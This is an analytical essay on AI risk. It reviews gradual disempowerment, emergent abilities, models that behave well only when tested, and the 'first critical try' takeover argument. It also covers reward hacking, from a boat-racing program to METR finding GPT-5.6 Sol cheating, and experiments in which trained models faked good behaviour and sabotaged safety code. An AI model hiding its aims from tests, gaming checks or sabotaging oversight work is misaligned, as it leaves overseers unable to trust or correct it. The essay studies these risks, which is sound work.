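*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no trigger or breakdown. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems become better and cheaper at those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. In this scenario, companies replace workers and then managers, and AI produces more and more of the culture that shapes people's opinions. The state may become more efficient while citizens lose any means of influencing it.

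Kulveit and colleagues think catastrophe could result from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", without an attack, an AI malfunction, or any single transformative advance in capability. Each decision along the way can be reasonable. A company that refuses to automate loses business to competitors that do, so even managers who foresee the outcome have reason to contribute to it.

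Chin describes one version of this path, in which AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford to live. He classifies it as unintentional and as the product of many AI systems rather than one. Most of the remedies therefore involve how society adopts AI and provides for people without work, rather than changes to the models. Testing each model for dangerous behaviour would do little, because this harm could occur even if every model passed.

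Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a related process in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning works well for pursuing goals that people can measure, but those often differ from what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime may end up discouraging victims from reporting it. As more of society runs on such measures, whole institutions do something like reward hacking, improving their statistics while people lose the ability to see what is going wrong or to change course.

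The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to the decisive hypothesis. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, because performing well while people are watching is a good way to gain it. Such systems could behave well for years, until a war or natural disaster gave them a chance to stop cooperating. Many might do so at about the same time, and by then people would depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Slow erosion can therefore make a sudden takeover easier, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

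### Whether society repairs the damage

Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people repair them. In the simplest model, institutions repair a fixed share of the outstanding damage every year, and the damage settles at a level given by

Eventual damage = damage added each year ÷ share repaired each year

Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage a year and institutions collapse at 40 units. If people repair a fifth of the damage each year, the total levels off at 25 and institutions never collapse. If they repair only a tenth, the total heads towards 50 and passes 40 in the sixteenth year. After three years the two societies would look almost the same, with about 12 and 14 units of damage. A record of present harms is therefore weak evidence of which path a society is on unless someone also measures the rate of repair.

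Kasirzadeh assumes that repair slows as damage grows. This can happen, for example, if disinformation discredits the journalists who would have exposed it. But damage can also make people try harder, as when the computer worms of the 2000s led companies to improve their security. The argument depends on which effect is stronger. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues show that present harms and a possible catastrophe share causes, but this does not settle that question.

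Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), concentrates on this gap. He argues that both accounts include the feedback that makes risks worse but leave out the feedback that holds them back. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are now often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise.

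Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest by calling it global and permanent. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state controls more tightly how companies use AI. Countries may therefore adopt AI at different speeds and respond to its harms differently. People may even change AI's course before the most powerful systems exist, because they act on what they expect. Jedlička calls such a reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to redirect AI development.

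Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, but he overstates how much others have neglected it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes partial recoveries, and she describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance prompts governments to impose more of it. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt and expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it, so the main disagreement is over whether resistance would work.

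The historical examples can't settle that, because past resistance relied on leverage that AI might remove. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI while studios still needed them, but a profession that AI had already replaced would have much less to bargain with. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance will get harder the longer people wait. Early resistance would be the best evidence against their forecast, and a lack of it would suggest they may be right.

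Resistance doesn't guarantee safety, either. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs, and says it could turn violent. A government that crushed a revolt might entrench the order the rebels opposed. He also warns against survivorship bias, because people alive today descend from societies that recovered, and nothing guarantees that the next recovery will succeed. His critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are better.

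### Shared causes and shared remedies

Another argument for joining the two debates is that no sharp boundary separates catastrophic harms from other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. They also describe many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. For example, AI that permanently excluded people from political power by undermining democracy would be an extreme case of a familiar problem.

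It is useful to know that hate speech and bomb instructions share a cause, because removing dangerous material from the training text might reduce both. But a model needs little ability to produce hate speech, while instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they are accurate, so the risk from weapons can grow much faster as models improve. A developer who saw complaints about hate speech fall could not conclude that the risk from weapons had fallen too.

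Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that applying lessons from present systems to future ones requires an extra premise, whose plausibility varies from case to case. A method for supervising a model that only writes text, for instance, may fail on other kinds of model. But they think work on present systems should count as safety research even when researchers don't defend that premise, since reducing present harm is worthwhile in itself. They also write that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. One can therefore accept their argument for a single field and still think that AI poses new hazards.

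They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funding to go to whatever work reduces harm most. They suspect that work on catastrophic risk would not have more merit than the rest, but they offer no estimates. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely could adopt their definition and still spend nearly the whole budget on preventing it.

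Their definition does avoid a problem with the accumulative argument. If present harms matter because they might lead to collapse, then harms that don't weaken any institution seem unimportant. A prisoner who loses parole because of biased software has suffered a serious injustice even if the courts keep working as before.

The political case for unity depends more on shared remedies than on shared causes. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that the two camps could support the same policies for different reasons. Independent audits are an obvious candidate, since an auditor can check both whether an AI system shows racial bias and whether it helps with cyberattacks. Kasirzadeh gives a technical example. Researchers first tried to make models' decisions understandable to address social harms such as discrimination, and similar work now helps them look for dangerous behaviour inside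 advanced models.

Shared remedies are a good reason to cooperate, but they are little evidence of shared causes, since one defence can guard against unrelated faults, as in the earlier example of the deleted customer database. Testing a system for racial bias also differs from testing whether it helps with cyberattacks, so a law that requires audits can nominally serve both camps while only one kind of test gets funded.

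The remedies can also conflict. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and many separate regulators to watch for accumulating harm. But in her 2040 scenario, the concentration of AI in a few companies causes record inequality. Strict licensing might keep dangerous models away from careless developers but give those few companies even more power. A government worried mainly about a sudden takeover might accept that, while one worried about gradual disempowerment would have reason to refuse.

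## The argument that more capable systems create new hazards

The accounts of gradual collapse start from harms that AI already causes. Other writers think that capability itself adds dangers, which even a complete record of present harms would miss. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, write that the capabilities behind AI's progress "inherently create new categories of risk". Derek Thompson suggested something similar when he called AI's dangers emergent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, that frontier AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, amplifies existing risks and also "introduces qualitatively novel challenges".

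There are several arguments that more capable AI systems create new hazards. They concern tasks that AI makes feasible, systems that behave well only when observed, failures that nobody gets a chance to correct, and dangers from groups of AI systems or from AI that builds AI. Each argument could be sound even if the others are not, and a sound one may still show only that a familiar hazard has passed some threshold.

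### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Many harmful projects succeed only if every part of them does. An intruder who enters a company's network and finds the right server has gained nothing if an alarm cuts the connection before the data leaves. If a task has n steps, and each has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then

Chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ

The table applies this to a task of 32 steps. The last column gives the longest task that a system would complete successfully at least half the time.

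| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps | Longest task with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent per step cuts its mistakes to a tenth, and a multi-step task that almost always failed now succeeds nearly three times in four. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same relationship and concludes that small gains in accuracy extend the feasible length of a task most when accuracy is already high.

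The argument for new danger assumes that models improve fairly smoothly at individual steps and that some harmful tasks have many steps, with no reward for completing only some of them. If both are true, an ordinary-looking upgrade can make a harmful task practical. Unlike in the earlier five-step attack, the odds of completing such a long task rise steeply regardless of what attackers decide.

Real agents do not fit the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that their accuracy changes during a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate might still explain much of the data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability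 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that agents completed 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve:

Chance of getting through a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, and κ determines whether the failure rate is constant (κ = 1) or falls as the task goes on (κ below 1). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an estimate of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and reports that Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, it would complete tasks four times as long 6 per cent of the time with a constant failure rate, but about 16 per cent of the time with κ at 0.7. The real threshold is therefore more gradual than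 the table suggests, and some dangerous tasks become possible earlier.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns against concluding from a falling failure rate that agents grow more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and each hour fails at 10 per cent of the remaining easy tasks and 50 per cent of the remaining hard ones. Its overall failure rate falls from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third, because hard tasks drop out faster than easy ones. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a real gain in reliability by running the same task many times.

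A good reply to the threshold argument is that defenders can add a step. Suppose the model completes all 32 original steps 72 per cent of the time, but the attacker must also get past a supplier who catches nine in ten suspicious orders. The overall chance of success falls to 7 per cent. This works only if AI gives little help with the extra step and the attacker cannot keep trying. If the model completes each of the original 32 steps 90 per cent of the time, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops the attacker after ten attempts reduces that chance to about 30 per cent. Attacks that are easy to repeat can therefore become dangerous long before a model is reliable.

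The threshold argument mostly describes known hazards. Data theft, for example, was a recognized hazard before AI agents could attempt it, and agents change how likely it is and how many people can carry it out. A model would create a new hazard if it completed a harmful task that no person could. The arithmetic allows for this but does not show that it will happen.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

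AI researchers have argued over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

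Another example from Wei and colleagues is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did about as well as chance, and its developers thought its design might be the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had suggested. The failure of the best model at the time was therefore poor evidence of what later models could do. Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as inadvertent deception and the creation of harmful content could emerge in the same way.

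In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the apparent suddenness of new abilities to how tests are scored. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. If an answer counts as correct only when all L tokens are right, and each token has probability p of being right, the expected score is roughly p to the power of L, the same formula as for the 32-step task. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is about L × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

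Suppose, for example, that models are tested on sums with five-digit answers. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 and then 90 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 and then 59 per cent. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same improvement therefore seems sudden when measured by fully correct answers but steady when measured by wrong digits.

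When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems, most of the sharp jump in performance with model size disappeared. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing systems by scoring them more harshly.

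Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that strict scoring might disguise steady progress. Their own check found that small models improved even while their test scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared in tests that asked only for a classification. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is itself all-or-nothing. They admitted that errors on different tokens are not independent, and stressed that they were not claiming that emergent abilities are impossible. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further in its coverage, reporting Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine found other scientists who thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

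Later work supports those scientists in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at intermediate points in training, using two large sets of exam questions. Scores rose sharply once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even on measures that gave credit for partial confidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The resulting models fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers on an addition task, again on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

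These experiments used fairly simple tests, and some used small models, so they do not show how often leading systems improve abruptly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejects the claim that emergence had "evaporated". It points to translation and arithmetic tasks on which improvement remained discontinuous, and criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Under that statistic, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four models would not count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it survives changes to the scoring, data and prompt, and if researchers can identify a mechanism inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

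The scoring explanation is only partly reassuring about misuse. A harmful task often does damage only if every step succeeds, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that tracks harm. Schaeffer and colleagues did improve the chance of a warning. An evaluator who knows which steps a harmful task requires can measure success at each one and estimate when the whole task will become feasible. She cannot do this for a task she has not thought of, and her estimate will be poor if success depends partly on chance differences between training runs.

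### Good behaviour under observation

Those forecasts rest on the assumption that a model performs in tests much as it does elsewhere. According to the oversight argument, this assumption could fail if a capable system can tell when people are checking it, has acquired unintended aims in training, and can work out that revealing those aims would lead its developers to retrain it or switch it off. Such a system would behave well whenever it believed someone was watching, so its good conduct would be weak evidence of its aims. Grey and Segerie use the common name "treacherous turn" for the outcome, in which a system that seemed aligned during training pursues different priorities once it is in use and capable enough.

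Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model. If the model has an ordinary fault that appears in 1 per cent of tasks, it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all, so a clean record practically rules that fault out. But a model that recognises every test and misbehaves only outside them is certain to pass. If the developer initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that she had such a model, a clean record would not change her estimate.

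People who doubt the argument can point out that the model would have to recognise nearly every test. If it failed to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaved in it, the developer would be as likely to catch it as to catch the ordinary fault. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, it could miss no more than about one in 10,000. A cautious model could avoid being caught by behaving well whenever it was unsure, but then it would also behave well in much of its ordinary work. Developers could increase its uncertainty by monitoring real tasks at random.

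If bad behaviour in a test would be evidence of hidden aims, good behaviour must be at least slight evidence against them, so not every result can support the argument. The defensible version is that good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, and gets weaker as models become better at recognising tests. Experiments on misbehaviour directly address the separate question of whether any present system has such aims.

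Faults that disappear during inspection existed before AI. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions in normal driving, which is equivalent to monitoring an AI system in real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI system could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it, and that behaviour would improve along with the model's general ability.

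So the type of hazard is familiar, but test results are less reliable evidence of safety. Better testing normally makes a product safer because testers find the remaining faults, but a more capable AI system could pass more tests without being any safer. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the difficulties of evaluating advanced systems. They also describe attempts to monitor models' internal activity and written reasoning, but warn that these signals may become less reliable as models and their users change. Restricting an agent's permissions still helps limit the harm if other safeguards fail.

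### The first failure that cannot be corrected

If tests can mislead, people may learn of a fault only when it causes harm. Engineers usually accept this to some degree, since bridges and aircraft became safer partly through accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people will not be able to rely on learning from accidents with AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations much further than its good behaviour does. They set out the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

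Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers develop safety methods on systems too weak to defeat humanity. At some point a developer may build a system that could win a conflict with people. Its situation would differ from that of every earlier system, because a rebellion could succeed. If the safety methods failed then, nobody would be able to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach once it has left.

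No experiment can fully reproduce the dangerous condition, because a test is safe only if the system cannot overcome human control, and the danger arises when it can. Grey and Segerie make the more general point that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards. This leads some researchers to favour prevention even when the probability of catastrophe is low.

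Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that its case relies on a sudden leap in capability that it does too little to establish, and the philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. Both expect more gradual progress, in which researchers can study systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, find out which methods fail and fix them. If they are right, researchers could also use those earlier systems to help check the dangerous one.

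Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could defeat human opposition, so there is still a first critical try. Gradual progress does change how much people can learn from the previous system, but this depends on whether behaviour changes as smoothly as capability. If two systems have the same unwanted aims, but one has a 1 per cent chance of defeating human opposition and the other has a 90 per cent chance, the weaker one has good reason to wait, so its behaviour provides no warning. A long series of well-behaved models could then end abruptly without a sudden change in their aims or abilities.

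That scenario requires every weaker system to wait until it could win. Many different models will exist, and some would probably try too early or too clumsily and fail. Collier and MacAskill expect people to learn from failures like these. Winning would also become harder as people acquired good AI tools and well-defended infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers will see failed attempts before a successful one, and whether they will slow down if they do.

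Some industries manage to build things that must work the first time. They often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several AI developers have started to write safety cases. But Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits a technology that changes so quickly. Safety cases were designed for mature technical systems, become less useful when risks are numerous or poorly defined, and cannot rule out dangers nobody has identified.

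The new element is an artefact that could take its own side in a conflict and win. Irreversibility alone is not new, because a large nuclear war might be irreversible too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in their book that such an artefact is possible, and their argument about the first critical try takes this as a premise. The premise alone would add a new hazard to the risk profile, and someone who rejects it can accept everything they say about learning from mistakes and still conclude that AI poses no new hazard of this kind.

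### Many agents, and AI that builds AI

The arguments so far concern one system at a time, as most tests do. But companies increasingly connect several agents, and a group can do things that none of its members could do alone. Suppose one agent is allowed to read customer records but not send email, another is allowed to send email but not read the records, and each passes its own security test. If the first can pass text to the second, an attacker who tricks the first can still get the records emailed out of the company.

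Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, before counting larger groups. Copies of one model also share its blind spots. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 per cent, so the second review takes extra work without catching more errors.

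Security engineers would recognise both problems. Safe software components have long combined into unsafe programs, and financial firms know how automated traders can amplify each other's mistakes. The usual remedies are to set permissions for the whole system, limit what its parts can pass to one another, and use reviewers that fail in different ways. Interaction is therefore a strong reason not to rely on tests of single models, but weaker evidence of a wholly new type of hazard. The case for a new type of hazard is stronger if agents can invent ways of working together that their operators did not provide, because the operators would then not know which connections to restrict.

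Another worry is that AI that builds AI could leave too little time for testing. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation speeds up research so that the next takes 80 per cent as long. The first five generations would take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. Outside testers who need six months to examine a model would keep up for four generations, then fall further behind with each new one. A model that helped train its successor could also pass on a flaw that neither it nor its developers had detected.

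The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because it would fit an infinite number of generations into five years. Sceptics expect physical limits to slow it down. If experiments take up 40 per cent of development time and AI cannot shorten them, then even instantaneous thinking would make development only 2.5 times as fast. In this example, a new generation would still arrive every 4.8 months, too quickly for testers who need six. Physical limits can therefore prevent an explosion in capability and still leave too little time for oversight. Testers could use AI to speed up their own work, but they would then have to trust the tools they were using.

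Self-improvement has the fewest precedents of all these possibilities. Companies have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people chose the goals and understood the methods. A system that took over that work might not do any harm itself, but it would leave less time to correct every other hazard. That would change the risk profile even if the list of hazards stayed the same.

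### What risk managers count as new

Ziosi and colleagues examined each stage of conventional risk management for difficulties caused by advanced AI. The challenges they attribute to frontier AI mostly concern how organisations find, measure and reduce risk. They do not list new hazards separately.

| Task | Established practice | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define responsibilities | Standards distinguish producers from users | Firms adapt and reuse models, so one firm can be both |
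| Set acceptable risk | Limits refer to the likelihood and severity of harm | Developers mostly set thresholds for capability instead |
| Choose a baseline | The point of comparison stays stable | Developers compare a model with people, their last model or a rival's |
| Identify hazards | Analysts study bounded, predictable systems | Interactions are complex and some events have no precedent |
| Test the system | Tests cover realistic conditions of use | Capable models may undermine tests, and few tests involve several agents |
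| Estimate likelihood | Analysts use records of past failures | No relevant record exists for loss of control |
| Select safeguards | Long use has shown where safeguards fail | Many safeguards are new and have little record in real use |
| Check for harm | Monitoring compares predictions with outcomes | Harm may build up over months, while tests often cover short exchanges |

Most of these difficulties affect evidence or remedies, two of the senses in which people call AI risk continuous, and they can arise even when the hazard is old. Fraud committed with AI needs no new explanation, for example, but a bank may still lack a stable baseline for judging how much risk the latest model adds.

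The difficulties with safeguards are the best documented. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also report that developers can suppress dangerous knowledge after training, but determined users can often bring it back. Filtering the training text is closer to the safety engineer's ideal of removing a danger at its source. Early results suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex subjects, such as parts of biology, but works poorly against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. The same filter may therefore not deal with both hate speech and weapons instructions, even though they have the same cause.

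The paper reviews other people's research and does not measure how much risk has changed. Two of its authors, Malcolm Murray and Ze Shen Chin, make some of the same points in their work on risk modelling, so the paper does not independently confirm those points. Of the 39 open problems it identifies, 19 are conflicts with established risk management and 8 reflect a lack of scientific agreement. The other 12 are failures to apply already accepted methods, such as planning for foreseeable misuse, and developers could start on those without settling whether the hazards are new.

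## Experiments on how misbehaviour changes as models improve

Researchers can test these arguments by studying reward hacking, which they have described for at least ten years in systems from game-playing programs to agents that write software. If its cause and remedies are the same now as in 2016, this part of AI's risk profile has grown without changing in kind. But the older evidence is a poor guide to the newer risk if stronger systems hide what they do or hack in ways that weaker ones showed no sign of.

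Researchers discovered most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in leading systems, according to the abstract of Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), as reproduced by Pulse Augur. A rise in reported cases may therefore partly mean that more people are looking. Experiments that compare weaker and stronger systems on the same task are better evidence of how misbehaviour changes as models improve.

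### A boat race in 2016

The best-known early case is a program that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

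Researchers at DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained the fault in terms of "shaping" rewards, the small payments that designers offer along the way because an untrained program rarely stumbles on the finish. Such payments can change which strategy is best unless they take a particular form. In its simplest version the form is

Reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ is a value that the designer gives each position, such as its distance along the course. A boat that goes round in a circle ends where it started, so its gains and losses cancel and circling earns nothing. CoastRunners paid for every target and never took anything back, so circling earned points for ever.

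In OpenAI's post, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei suggested several remedies. A program could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its behaviour, or train on many similar games, which might give it a "common sense" idea of winning. Developers of language models have since done something close to all of these by training the models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of their output. Any current model can explain the aim of a boat race. The remedies made the models far more useful, but they did not end reward hacking.

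### Sudden changes in stronger agents

The boat example involved only one program. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable programs exploit a flawed reward more. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulations. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure for the intended one, and some monitored only part of the system. They trained programs on each flawed reward, then scored them on the true one. They varied capability mainly by making the program larger, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

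| Simulation | Flawed rewards | Effect of larger programs on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling self-driving cars in traffic | 4 | Fell under three, suddenly each time |
| Setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic | 2 | Fell under one, suddenly |
| Flying a plane in the video game Riverraid | 2 | Did not fall |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | Fell gradually |

In one traffic simulation, programs were meant to shorten journeys but were rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small programs learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the highway with little disturbance. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres a second, the average is 25. If it never moves and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the waiting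 car never finishes its journey.

A sudden change like this can happen without a sudden gain in ability. Suppose the intended strategy always earns 10 points of measured reward, while an exploit earns 4, 7, 9 and then 11 as programs become more skilful. Only the fourth program will use the exploit. All-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many apparent jumps in ability, does not explain the suddenness here, because journey time is a continuous measure.

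Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, with mostly similar results. Programs that could control a car more precisely, or that had better information about infections, did worse on the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under one of the flawed measures, even though increasing the program's size had not.

Checking the flawed rewards in advance would often have been falsely reassuring, because in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the measured and true rewards rose and fell together, even where hacking later occurred. They also built detectors that compared each program with a smaller one that people had already approved. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The best result on any task was about 89 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

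The researchers built the faults into these small simulations, and four of the nine did no damage as the programs grew. Some of the "misbehaviour" was also competent work towards an incompletely specified goal. The larger pandemic program imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the overall level of restrictions low. It lost points because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a crisis. Still, the study is unusually clean evidence on how misbehaviour changes with capability, because the flaw in the reward stayed the same as capability rose. The behaviour of weaker programs did not predict that of stronger ones.

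### Cheating by language models

Agents built on language models have the same incentive to cheat when a computer checks their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reports that current agents often cheat on such checks and reason explicitly about fooling them. Some cheat even though their written reasoning mentions an instruction not to. Several of the review's sources also find that the exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones, than before.

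Unlike the boat-racing program, these agents can state what their developers want, so knowing people's intentions is not enough to prevent reward hacking. But the agents may not regard what they do as cheating. MIRI cites a researcher, Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes and concluded that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Ambiguous instructions may explain some of these cases, and if so, clearer instructions would help.

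*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests of current models, including agents whose behaviour shifts as they gather experience. It found that reward hacking persisted in these agents at a noticeable level and that safety reminders gave "only superficial protection".

By June 2026 cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement of capability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The test uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits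 a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden information about the expected answers.

The estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have done the task honestly |
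| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows the ability the task was meant to test |

None of the assumptions is safe, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to complete it honestly. Discarding those runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure is also far beyond the longest tasks in the test. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

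Here the model's propensity to cheat made it impossible to measure its capability well. A regulator whose rules depend on capability thresholds would have had to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR's result is weaker evidence that cheating rises with ability, because it concerns one model and METR thinks the wording of instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

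### Misconduct that spreads beyond its task

A model that only cheated at coding tests would be a modest danger, but two experiments suggest that a narrow fault can change how a model behaves in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model a set of selected questions on other subjects. About 20 per cent of its answers were hostile to people or otherwise badly misaligned, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

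The effect depended on the reason for the flawed code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same flaws produced no broad change. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from the first set of examples to act like someone who secretly harms people, and carried this over to other subjects.

Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples, so their experiment left open whether ordinary training could have a similar effect. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models, choosing ones on which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it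 began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and faking good behaviour. When they asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, in which people reward good answers in conversation. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

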